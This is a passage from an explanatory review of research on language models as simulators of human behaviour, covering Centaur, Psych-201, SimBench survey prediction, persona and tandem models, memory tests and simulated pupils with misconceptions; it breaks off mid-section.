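Post-training hurt predictions of human behavior most in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people use and understand language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models have an advantage in psycholinguistics because they are models of human language, and that post-training for other goals reduces it. The result for reasoning is consistent with later GPT models no longer giving the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

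### Base models and assistants move apart

Each generation of Qwen base models predicted people better than the last. But the harm done by instruction tuning also grew, from an average d of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

These base models became more human-like as they became more capable, so the claim that the gap between machines and people widens with capability fails for them. The claim has some support for assistants, because newer assistants fall further short of their own base models. A new assistant could still predict people better than an old one if its base model improved by more than the extra loss in post-training. The trend also comes from a single family of models, and other developers may have changed their post-training in other ways.

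### Reading times

Earlier research on reading found that even base models can become less human-like as they improve. When people read a sentence, they tend to spend longer on words they did not expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is to a language model by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log P(word | the words before it)

Surprisal is the same calculation as the loss on a participant's response, applied to the text the participant is reading. After "She spread butter on the", a model might give "toast" a probability of 50%, which is a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and "ladder" a probability of 0.01%, which is 9.2 nats. If the model's probabilities resemble a reader's expectations, its surprisal should help predict how long the reader spends on each word.

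*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models on two sets of reading data. It found that the better a model was at predicting text, the worse its surprisal matched people's reading times.

The larger models underestimated how long people spend reading names and overestimated how long they spend on function words, such as conjunctions. Oh and Schuler suggest that large models memorise sequences from their training text. A model that has memorised an article about a little-known politician will expect her surname after her first name, but most readers have never heard of her and slow down at the surname, so the model underestimates their reading time.

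*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) varied model size and the amount of training text. Most models of a size common at the time predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and further training made their word predictions less human-like. Oh attributes the poor fit of large models mainly to their huge amounts of training data. Post-training also seems to worsen the fit. Binz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kuribayashi and others in which base models predicted reading times better than instruction-tuned models.

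Base models therefore became more human-like on Psych-201 but less human-like on reading times. However, the Psych-201 trend is across model generations, while the reading studies varied model size and training data. The studies also give the models different information. On Psych-201, the input includes a participant's earlier responses, so if the person has rejected several real English words, a model can infer that they will probably reject more. A more capable model should be better at such inferences. In the reading studies, surprisal is calculated from text that contains no information about how much the reader knows. The model's expectations come from far more text than anyone could read, and further training makes them less like a reader's.

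### Training a model on human choices

Giving a model details such as a participant's age and nationality made almost no difference to its predictions on Psych-201, but training on human choices can make a large difference. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers left the model's original parameters unchanged and added new ones, amounting to 0.15% of the original number, which they trained only to predict the participants' responses. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor and produced a model named Centaur.

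The researchers compared Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models, which psychologists design to describe how people perform a particular kind of task. A cognitive model of learning, for example, might raise its estimate of an option's value after each reward and choose options with higher estimates more often. The table shows the average loss in nats, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
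|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice between three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had one. Its 0.14-nat improvement over Llama in the first row is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to a person's actual choice from 56% to 64%. Cohen's d for this improvement is only 0.20 because losses vary so much from one response to the next. The declines from post-training may likewise matter more than their small values of d suggest.

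The other rows are harder tests because Centaur had not trained on those experiments, though some were more familiar than others. In the second row, participants flew on magic carpets instead of travelling in spaceships. Centaur had trained on choices between two options and between more than three, so choices between three were not very different. The logic questions were further from its training, which included no studies of logical reasoning.

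The comparison with cognitive models was also somewhat unequal. Psychologists usually fit these models separately to each participant, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In the first row, each cognitive model had to use the same settings for every participant, while Centaur could adapt to each person from the earlier part of the transcript.

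In the 2026 paper, Binz and colleagues retested Centaur on Psych-201 experiments it had not trained on. It improved predictions by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Even with that uncertainty, this is good evidence that further training does not have to make a model less human-like. The effect depends on whether developers train the model to predict people's answers or to give correct ones.

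### Does Centaur use the task?

Critics suspect that Centaur predicts people's choices without making much use of information about the options. People often repeat a choice or alternate between options, so their earlier choices can help predict the next one. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated information about the task from the history of choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when it had no task information, but did worse than them on some tasks when it had no history of choices.

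Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and altered the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the rest of the transcript. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J after the symbol that marks a response. Centaur again beat the cognitive models on all four.
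- They removed everything except the participant's choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns. The second test is weak evidence for this, because Centaur is meant to predict what the participant will do. If a participant is told always to press J but presses other keys, a good predictor should infer that they are ignoring the instruction. The third test shows more clearly that the choices alone contain a lot of usable information. But Centaur did significantly better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones, so it does make some use of the task.

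*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the shortcut hypothesis. In the stronger version, earlier choices contain all the information a model needs, which is hard to reconcile with Centaur's better results on the original transcripts. In the other, the model predicts the next choice from the recurring arrangement of the text without using its meaning. Neither earlier study tested this properly, because each covered only four experiments and removed whole parts of the transcript instead of removing only the content and keeping the arrangement. The answer may also differ between tasks. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Oh and Gobet in which models like Centaur used different information in different tasks.

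Earlier choices can be a legitimate input to a model of people. The same paper cites a 2005 experiment by Lau and Glimcher in which describing behaviour from one trial to the next required both past rewards and past choices. A person may stick with an option out of habit, and a model that ignores this will predict them badly. But a model can also use a habit in the data to make predictions without representing why the person began choosing that option.

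This concern also applies to Psych-201, because every model in that study was given the participant's earlier responses. Newer base models may score better partly because they are better at continuing a sequence of choices, rather than because they model human thinking better.

### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

Namazova and colleagues argue that predicting a person's next choice is different from behaving like that person. Suppose someone chooses the left option 50 times, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and chooses the right one for the next 50 trials. A program that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice will be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. Its one error will be on the switch, the decision that the experiment was designed to study. If the same program plays the game itself, it will keep choosing its first option.

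They therefore had Centaur complete experiments by itself, with its own earlier choices in the transcript in place of a person's. In one task, the first option paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and these odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. An instruction-tuned Llama of the same size was worse at predicting choices in this task but switched more convincingly when it played. The comparison choices came from a simple learning program, not from people, so this is better evidence that a model can predict choices well without reproducing them well than that Llama is more human-like.

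For the second task, they had human data. In this task, people choose between two options, and they explore more when they have many choices left because they can still use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect, and its choices did not improve over the course of a game as people's did. Binz and colleagues had reported a more favourable result for the same task in the Centaur paper, where Centaur played alone, earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams summarised the behaviour differently, and a similar average reward is the weaker test because two players can earn the same amount by making different choices at different times.

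The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. Participants work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. People sometimes stick with the old rule after a change, or abandon the right rule too soon. Centaur made both kinds of mistake too, but substantially more often.

The Centaur paper includes two more successful simulations. The first used a game in which some people plan ahead, others repeat choices that were rewarded, and others do a mixture of the two. Centaur's runs showed the same variety, so it reproduced some of the differences between people and not just their average behavior. In the second, Centaur predicted the moves of people and of an artificial agent in economic games. Like the original participants, it predicted the people more accurately.

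### Memory without limits

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers, Puebla and colleagues object that Centaur lacks the basic limits of the human mind. Jeffrey Bowers described two of their tests in a comment on the blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). In a memory test where people can repeat about seven digits, Centaur often recalled 256 correctly. In a reaction-time test, it gave accurate responses with a stated time of one millisecond, or any other time the researchers asked for.

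According to Bowers, *Nature* declined to publish the critique. The journal's editor wrote that Centaur's developers had acknowledged it was not a theory, and that the model should not be expected to reproduce behaviour in extreme situations. Bowers replied that limited short-term memory is not an extreme expectation. This is a good point about human mistakes, because forgetting a long list is one of the most ordinary mistakes people make. Centaur learned to predict the responses in its training experiments, but it kept Llama's access to everything in the prompt even after training on human choices.

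The editor's letter is only a second-hand response to the critics. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's study by publication. It also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study. Burr thought the broader programme was still viable, since Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks and Centaur did best with the original text. But he thought the burden of proof had shifted to the programme's supporters.

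### From predictions to theories

A model could predict people's behaviour very well without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it offers no mechanism for how people make decisions. With suitable training, the same method would probably predict any data with regular patterns, whether or not the data came from people. Centaur's difficulty in predicting the artificial agent does not answer this objection, because Centaur had been trained on people's choices, not the agent's.

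Binz and colleagues described Centaur as a step towards a theory of the mind and left the theory itself to future research. But they showed how an opaque model could help psychologists find one. In an experiment they reanalysed, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product positively. Given the data, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

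This rule described the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much less well than Centaur. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert had approved of it. The researchers revised the rule so that it combined the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability, instead of using reliability only to break ties. The revised rule fitted the data as well as Centaur and was simple enough to understand.

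*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) extended this approach to a version of the task with numerical ratings. Centaur had not trained on that version, but its simulated choices were still useful for discovering theories that also applied to people. The paper says this was partly because the task closely resembled Centaur's training data. Participants also received no feedback, so the model had no correct answer to default to, and each choice was independent of the last, avoiding the kind of sequence Namazova and colleagues found difficult for Centaur. For tasks further from Centaur's training, the paper recommends going back to human participants.

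## Standing in for survey respondents

A pollster wants to know how a population divides on a question. A language model could stand in for the population by answering the question many times, each time prompted to answer as a different person, such as a retired farmer or a young nurse. Argyle, Busby and others (2023) tried this in *Out of One, Many*, using descriptions of American survey participants, and found that the model's answers divided much as those of the matching groups did. Results like this encouraged many researchers to try language models in place of human participants.

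### Crowds that know too much

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, found a case where this approach fails. Their simulated crowds answered factual questions more accurately than real people would.

Suppose 100 people guess how many bones an adult has. The answer is 206, but some will say 100 and others 400. The middle guess may still be close to the truth, which is why crowds interest psychologists. The right number appears many times in a capable model's training data. If the model plays 100 characters and answers 206 for each, the simulated crowd gets the average right but makes none of the errors. A persona prompt changes the character without removing what the model has learned. Greater capability directly makes the imitation worse in this case, and a weaker model that hadn't reliably learned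 the number might have produced a more believable crowd.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in newer models. Both base models and assistants struggle to "unknow" things that their character would not know. Base models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. Kang and colleagues offer this as an observation, without measurements.

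Opinion questions, such as whether taxes should rise, don't raise this problem because they have no right answer for the model to give, but the model can still be wrong about how people divide on them.

### A common test for simulated populations

Early studies of simulated respondents used different questions and measures, so their results were hard to compare. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 existing datasets into one test. The questions cover political opinions, personality, risky choices, moral dilemmas, jokes to rate and factual problems, and the participants came from more than 130 countries. For each multiple-choice question, the model receives a description of a group of people and predicts what share of them chose each option.

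The score measures how much better the prediction is than an even split between the options:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even split's distance from people)

The distance is the share of answers one would have to change to turn one set of percentages into the other. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. An even split is 20 points away from them. A model that predicts 60% and 40% is 10 points away and scores 50. A model that predicts that everyone will choose A is 30 points away and scores −50, although it correctly named the more popular answer. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula would fail on a question where people really did split evenly.)

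The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5, most of the others scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Noise in the human data probably explains little of this shortfall, because Hu and colleagues chose datasets with many participants, and a large group's percentages are much more stable than one person's answers. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

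Models did best on opinions and attitudes and worse at predicting choices, such as which gamble people would take. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because language models learn about actions only from what people write about them, and people often fail to do what they say they will. Kang and colleagues recommend asking a simulated person what they have just done instead of what they are going to do, but did not test this.

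On questions about manipulating others, believing in conspiracies and rating jokes, the best models' predictions were often less accurate than assuming an even split among the answers. Hu and colleagues connect this to post-training, which discourages models from expressing objectionable views. That explanation is plausible for manipulation and conspiracy theories, but less so for jokes.

### Where people agree and where they divide

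Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted the questions by entropy, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread, scaled so that 0 means everyone gave the same answer and 1 means an even split. On questions where people largely agreed, instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a question with two options is a split of about 76% to 24%. Above that level, instruction tuning lowered scores.

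The researchers explain this pattern by the different penalties that the two stages of training impose. Both penalties use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log[p(x) / q(x)]

In training a base model, p is how often each continuation occurs in human text and q is the model's probability for it. Suppose people divide evenly between two answers and a model gives them 99% and 1%. The penalty is 1.61 nats, and it would be infinite if the model dropped the second answer. Post-training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers, swaps the roles, so p is the model's probability and q is the target's. With the same numbers, the penalty is only 0.64 nats, and dropping the second answer raises it to only 0.69. A model can therefore drop an answer that makes up half the target with little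 penalty. Post-training also changes the target from what people write to what earns a high reward.

Hu and colleagues separated two effects of instruction tuning in a statistical analysis of the tuned models' scores. Narrower predictions lowered the scores by 1.7 points, while the remaining effect, probably from following the instructions better, raised them by 6.5. Instruction tuning therefore helped overall, which seems to contradict Binz and colleagues' finding that it nearly always makes models worse at predicting people.

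The two studies tested tuned models differently. Binz and colleagues scored the probability a model gave to each participant's next response. Hu and colleagues did much the same with base models, but they asked tuned models to write out percentages for the whole group, because this worked far better than reading the models' probabilities. A tuned model in SimBench therefore described a group rather than answering as one of its members. It may correctly estimate that a quarter of a population believes something, yet never give that answer when it plays a member of the population. A pollster could avoid this problem by asking for the percentages and drawing simulated answers from them.

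Centaur, the Llama model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.5 on SimBench, better than its base model but well below the 16.6 of the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama. On this test, then, training on laboratory choices also improved predictions of surveys, but less than general instruction tuning did. Centaur kept the base model's strength on questions that divide people, while the instruction-tuned version did best where people agree.

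### Better models, better simulations

Some of SimBench's results contradict the idea that more capable models are worse at imitating people. Within a model family, each doubling in size added roughly the same number of points to the score. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 scored −12.0 with 3 billion parameters, 23.8 with 32 billion and 27.6 with 72 billion. The base versions also improved with size, but more slowly.

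Hu and colleagues then compared eight models' SimBench scores with their results on capability tests. The correlation was 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions on many subjects, and 0.86 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was only 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. Eight models are too few for precise figures. By the usual formula, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from about −0.3 to 0.9 for mathematics. The link with broad knowledge is therefore fairly secure, but it remains uncertain whether the link with mathematics is weaker.

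More reasoning did not help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens before answering, and OpenAI's o4-mini gained about one point from greater reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suspect that careful deliberation is poorly suited to the task because people often answer by rule of thumb.

This is strong evidence that larger and better-informed models are better at estimating how a population will answer. It is weaker evidence that they are better at answering as members of that population, because the highest scores came from models that wrote out percentages. Both this result and the overly accurate crowds may come from the same broad knowledge. A model trained on a wide range of text may have learned both how many bones an adult has and how badly people guess. It may give the correct number when asked to play a person, but it can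 use what it learned about people's guesses when asked for their spread.

### From groups to individuals

Argyle and others tested whether a model can match particular groups, and SimBench shows that this is harder than matching a whole population. Hu and colleagues used five large surveys and asked the five best models to predict the answers of groups defined by one characteristic, such as people aged 30 to 49. Average scores were 1.3 to 4.6 points lower than for the whole population's answers to the same questions. The drop was largest, at 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they were, and only 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differed most, so the drop on a typical survey question is probably smaller.

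For some purposes, even a perfect match to a group is not enough. A digital twin is a model meant to answer as one particular person would, and a short description may give it very little to work with. Suppose 60% of young people and 40% of old people support a policy, in a population with equal numbers of each. A model that knows someone's age and answers at random with the right probability will reproduce both percentages almost exactly in a large sample. But it will give the same answer as the person it represents only 52% of the time:

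0.60² + 0.40² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52

As with the chess programs, always giving the most common answer would match more individuals (60%), but the simulated groups would no longer split between answers as the real groups do.

Describing respondents by age improves log-likelihood only slightly. Without knowing anyone's age, the best possible prediction is 50%, with an average loss of 0.69 nats. Knowing it lowers the loss to 0.67, even though the groups differ by 20 percentage points, which would be a major finding in a poll.

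Binz and colleagues tested this with real participants in Psych-201. Before each transcript, they added a short mock interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, where available. The effect on predictions ranged from slightly harmful (Cohen's d of −0.02) to slightly helpful (0.02). It was no larger in studies of how behaviour changes with age, where a participant's age should matter most.

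This is good evidence that adding a few personal details does not turn a language model into a digital twin. It is less clear that the models failed to use those details, since even perfect use might have helped very little, as the example shows. The models were also given each participant's earlier responses, which may have revealed more about the person than age or education could.

Richer information might help more. In 2024, Park and others built language-model agents of about 1,000 people from long interviews about their lives. They judged each agent against how consistently the person repeated their own survey answers two weeks later, which sets a noise ceiling for that individual. If someone repeats only 80% of their answers, an agent that matches 60% of the original answers has reached three-quarters of what one could reasonably expect. Binz and colleagues used an interview's question-and-answer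 format but included only basic facts, so their result is not evidence against agents built from hours of someone's own words.

According to Kang and colleagues, simulated answers to personality questionnaires match human averages well but show stronger correlations between traits than real people's answers do. For example, if sociable people are somewhat more likely to be organised, simulated sociable people may be much more likely to be. Each trait would look realistic on its own, but the simulated population would contain too few people with unusual combinations of traits.

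### Persona mixtures and tandem models

Kang and colleagues argue that most of these failures come from asking an assistant to act out a description. They call a base model a persona mixture model, because it learned from many writers without being told who they were. Its prediction for the next message u, given the conversation so far c, is in effect an average over all the people who might be writing:

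p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) · p(z | c) dz

Here z stands for everything relevant about the writer, such as their beliefs, mood and goals. The less the conversation reveals about the writer, the more kinds of person remain possible and the more the model's replies vary. Post-training gives the model one consistent voice, so it no longer adapts to the writer in this way.

On this view, a label such as "a nurse aged 30" fits a huge number of different people, so a model that plays the nurse differently on two occasions has not made a mistake. Kang and colleagues therefore define the persona with samples of a person's own messages. If researchers need to know the simulated person's age or politics, they can ask the model afterwards.

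The test used conversations rather than surveys. Base models and assistants continued real exchanges from Reddit, from two collections of chats with AI systems, and from two sets of conversations in which people planned trips or made bookings. In one trip-planning conversation, the user had a private list of wishes, and the other person opened by asking how the user was. The real user and the base model only said they were well, while the instruction-tuned model went straight on to ask for places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. Assistants expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per message on average, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Part of this difference may come from the method, because assistants tended to copy the wording of the list, which made their wishes easier to count.

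Base models sometimes write messages that stray from the subject or no longer fit what the person wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore paired a base model with an assistant in what they call a tandem model. The base model writes several possible replies, and the assistant picks one without changing it. The table shows results for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, with an assistant version of Qwen3 choosing the replies. The scores use MAUVE, which compares a set of machine-written messages with a set of human ones. A score of 1 means no measured difference.

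| Conversations | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Tandem model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| WildChat (chats with AI) | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| LMSYS (chats with AI) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| MultiWOZ (bookings) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DialOp (trip planning) | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The base model did much better than the assistant on chats with AI systems but had no advantage on bookings. The tandem model was clearly better than the base model only on bookings, where it also came closest to matching the order in which people ask for things, give details and say thanks. This gain depended on which base model wrote the replies. With Qwen3's base version, adding the assistant lowered the bookings score from 0.71 to 0.40.

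Kang and colleagues report that tandem models had the best accuracy and diversity overall, but their full results do not support the diversity claim. In all five sets of conversations, the Mistral base model wrote more varied replies on its own than when the assistant chose among them. The evidence for using base models is therefore stronger than the evidence for adding an assistant to supervise them.

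A supervisor might still help with characters who know too much. Kang and colleagues are exploring a version in which the supervisor estimates how likely someone with the character's background is to know a fact, and accepts replies that use the fact only at that rate. In the example of the bones, if one person in ten knows the number, about one in ten simulated people would give it.

### Replacing descriptions with equations

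Another remedy is to tell the model how a person reasons instead of who they are. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose records run from 1674 to 1913. In the paper's persuasion game, a prosecutor presents evidence in stages and a language model playing the court decides whether to convict.

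Cheng and colleagues described the court's reasoning with equations that psychologists and economists use for the ways people change their minds. One of them, Grether's model, can be written in terms of odds:

new odds of guilt = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a belief. Suppose the court starts with even odds and hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of guilt. A court with a β of 0.5 reacts too weakly and reaches only 67%, while one with a β of 2 overreacts and reaches 94%. A court with an α below 1 gives too little weight to what it believed before. Researchers can control how a simulated population varies by giving each person different values.

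Cheng and colleagues compared the method with persona prompts, which described the court's tendencies in words, such as a habit of overreacting to evidence. They used the real verdicts to estimate α, β and a conviction threshold for each of 446 court sessions, then had seven language models decide the cases from ten of these sessions. The equations raised agreement with the real verdicts by 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points for five of the models. Claude Sonnet 4 improved most, from 71.1% to 80.2%, and GPT-5.4 rose from 73.6% to 78.2%.

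The two Llama models did slightly worse with equations. The larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, matched 79.6% of verdicts when given only a persona, almost as many as Claude Sonnet 4 with the equations. The comparison also favoured the equations somewhat, because their values came from the verdicts of the same sessions, while the persona prompts gave only the direction of each bias. Part of the gain may come from more precise information about each court, not from its mathematical form.

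Small models often failed to follow the equations at all, so Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three of them to follow a specified bias more closely. This reduced the error in the models' stated beliefs by 26.5% on a test that put extreme values into the equations. Cheng and colleagues present these values as new to the models, but many fell within the ranges used in training. The error measures distance from the equation's answer, not from what any person believed, so the trained models will resemble people only as far as the equation does.

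## Asking a capable model to act less capable

Like Centaur, ordinary language models can repeat much longer lists of digits than people can. To imitate a person in a memory test, a model has to perform below its ability and make the mistakes a person would make. Limiting a chess engine's search made it play worse but did not lead it to make human mistakes, and survey responses simulated with persona prompts still showed too much knowledge. More recent studies have examined whether language models can perform below their ability when they take memory tests or play pupils and chatbot users.

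### Ten memory tests

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to nine language models and to 50 people recruited through Prolific. In the digit span test, participants see digits one at a time and then type them in order. The lists get longer until the participant fails twice at one length, and the score is the longest length at which they got both lists right. In other tests, participants judge whether a word has already appeared, keep track of who lives in which city as people move, or study a map for a minute and then answer questions about routes from memory.

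Each model took each test 50 times under each of three prompts. The plainest prompt only described the task. A second told the model to simulate a human participant and explained the conditions, such as a text disappearing after three minutes. The most explicit prompt added that humans have limited memory and sometimes make mistakes. The table gives average scores for people and for GPT-5.4. The last column shows the effect of a program that lets the model keep only four notes.

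| Test | People | GPT-5.4, task only | GPT-5.4, reminded of limited memory | GPT-5.4, four notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in order (up to 20) | 6.9 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Digits in reverse (up to 20) | 5.9 | 20 | 19.9 | 12 |
| Words judged correctly before the third error (up to 100) | 34.5 | 100 | 100 | 19.2 |
| Residents tracked (up to 10) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 10 | 8.7 |
| N-back | 87% | 93% | 92% | 95% |
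| Routes on a map (out of 15) | 11.0 | 15 | 15 | 14.9 |
| Recipes for making objects (out of 15) | 12.6 | 15 | 13 | 15.0 |
| Order of events in a story (out of 10) | 8.0 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Facts from a passage (out of 10) | 7.1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Story retold (similarity to the original, up to 1) | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

With the task-only prompt, all nine models repeated 20 digits, which they could copy from the prompt. Wang and colleagues describe the models' scores as near the ceiling on every test, but in their detailed results, Llama 3.3 70B got only 32% of the n-back items right, and Llama 3 8B did worse than people on the recipes.

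Reminding the models that human memory is limited had little effect on most tests. Five of the nine models still repeated all 20 digits. Two versions of Qwen3-8B fell to about 13, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking fell to 4.3, well below people. GPT-5.4 kept track of more residents with the reminder than without it. The main exception was retelling a story, which most models did less exactly when asked to act like people. This may be easier because a loose retelling is partly a matter of style.

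The researchers also measured how closely each model's spread of scores matched people's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With the task-only prompt, most models averaged between 0.60 and 0.63 over the ten tests. The reminder raised GPT-5.4's average by only 0.01 and did not change Claude Opus 4.6's. The researchers found no evidence that frontier models simulated human memory better than weaker ones. Llama 3 8B had the best average with the task-only prompt, at 0.77, but only because it failed more often, not because it was imitating people.

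### Limiting what a model can store

The four-note program, called Compactor, is based on an estimate that people can hold about four chunks in mind at once. A chunk is a group of items that someone remembers as a unit, such as a person's name and job. The model reads the material and writes up to four notes. The program then removes the material, and the model must answer from its notes.

Compactor raised the average match for Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 0.60 to 0.87. It helped the strongest models less, bringing GPT-5.4 to 0.74 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.67. Compactor also did better than having the model write an ordinary short summary, which the researchers tested on two of the models, so its benefit does not come only from making the model summarise.

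The digit scores suggest that the strongest models changed so little because they didn't fully follow Compactor's instructions. The instructions tell the model to put no more than three items of a sequence in each note, so a model that obeyed could keep at most 12 digits. GPT-5.4 recalled 19 and Claude Opus 4.6 recalled 20, so they must have stored more than the instructions allowed. The program enforced a limit on the number of notes but relied on the prompt to keep each one short. Compactor is therefore also partly a prompting method, and a strict limit on note length would test restriction better.

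Wang and colleagues also tested whether a more forgetful model could help a teacher choose a text. They wrote ten fictional biographies in four versions each, some with harder vocabulary, repeated facts or irrelevant details, and asked 100 people to read one each and answer questions from memory. Without Compactor, frontier models predicted that readers would remember everything. Llama 3 8B with Compactor did best, picking the more memorable of two texts about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gains were inconsistent across models. The recorded ranking was also noisy because each text had an average of only 2.5 readers, so even a perfect model of human memory would sometimes have disagreed with it.

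### How people forget digits

Digit span can also show the difference between forgetting at random and forgetting as people do. Suppose a program gets each digit wrong with the same probability q, whatever happened to the digit before. It will repeat a seven-digit list perfectly half the time if

(1 − q)⁷ = 0.5

which gives a q of about 9.4%. Such a program could have a human digit span, but its errors would be scattered through the list. After one wrong digit, the chance that the next is wrong would still be 9.4%. In people's answers, Wang and colleagues found that it was 71.2%.

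People's errors come in runs, possibly because a person who forgets a digit often leaves it out, which shifts all the later ones. If the list is 3917428 and someone forgets the 1, they may type 397428. Compared position by position, every digit from the third onwards is wrong, although the person forgot only one.

The models' errors, like people's, were not random, but they followed a different pattern. When reminded of limited memory, the models usually got one or two digits wrong in the middle of the list. Their wrong answers had the right length 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people, and a wrong digit followed another wrong digit 56.1% of the time. These figures come almost entirely from Qwen models, because the others made hardly any mistakes. With Compactor, models tended to keep the beginning of the list and lose the rest, as in 31034 for 31034131, and the figure for consecutive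 errors rose to 94.1%. Compactor brought the models' scores closer to people's but did not reproduce the human error pattern.

### Pupils with a misconception

A teacher in training could practise on a simulated pupil, but only if the pupil is consistently wrong. For example, a pupil might always subtract the smaller digit from the larger. For 182 − 125, the pupil should borrow a ten and subtract 5 from 12 in the units column, but instead subtracts 2 from 5 and writes 3. The tens column gives 8 − 2 = 6 and the hundreds column gives 0, so the pupil answers 63 instead of 57.

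In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) tested whether models could follow a faulty rule like this. They gave each model a multiple-choice maths question and a description of a misconception, and asked for the answer a pupil with that misconception would choose. Teachers had written the questions and matched the wrong options to misconceptions.

| Model | Solved the question | Gave the answer implied by the misconception |
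|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

All four models were better at solving the questions than at getting them wrong in the specified way. But working out what follows from a false rule also takes reasoning, and the models that solved more questions were generally better at this too, so capability did not hinder them here.

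Keeping to the misconception during a conversation is harder. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, told seven models to play a pupil who had given a particular wrong answer, without telling them which misconception had caused it. A simulated teacher then replied in one of three ways. The relevant hint addressed the real misconception. The irrelevant hint addressed a different mistake on a similar topic. The generic reply said only that the answer was wrong. The researchers argue that a faithful pupil should usually switch to the right answer only after the relevant hint. They measured this by

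selective flip score = F_relevant − (F_irrelevant + F_generic) / 2

where each F is the share of pupils who switched to the right answer. The table shows results for arithmetic problems.

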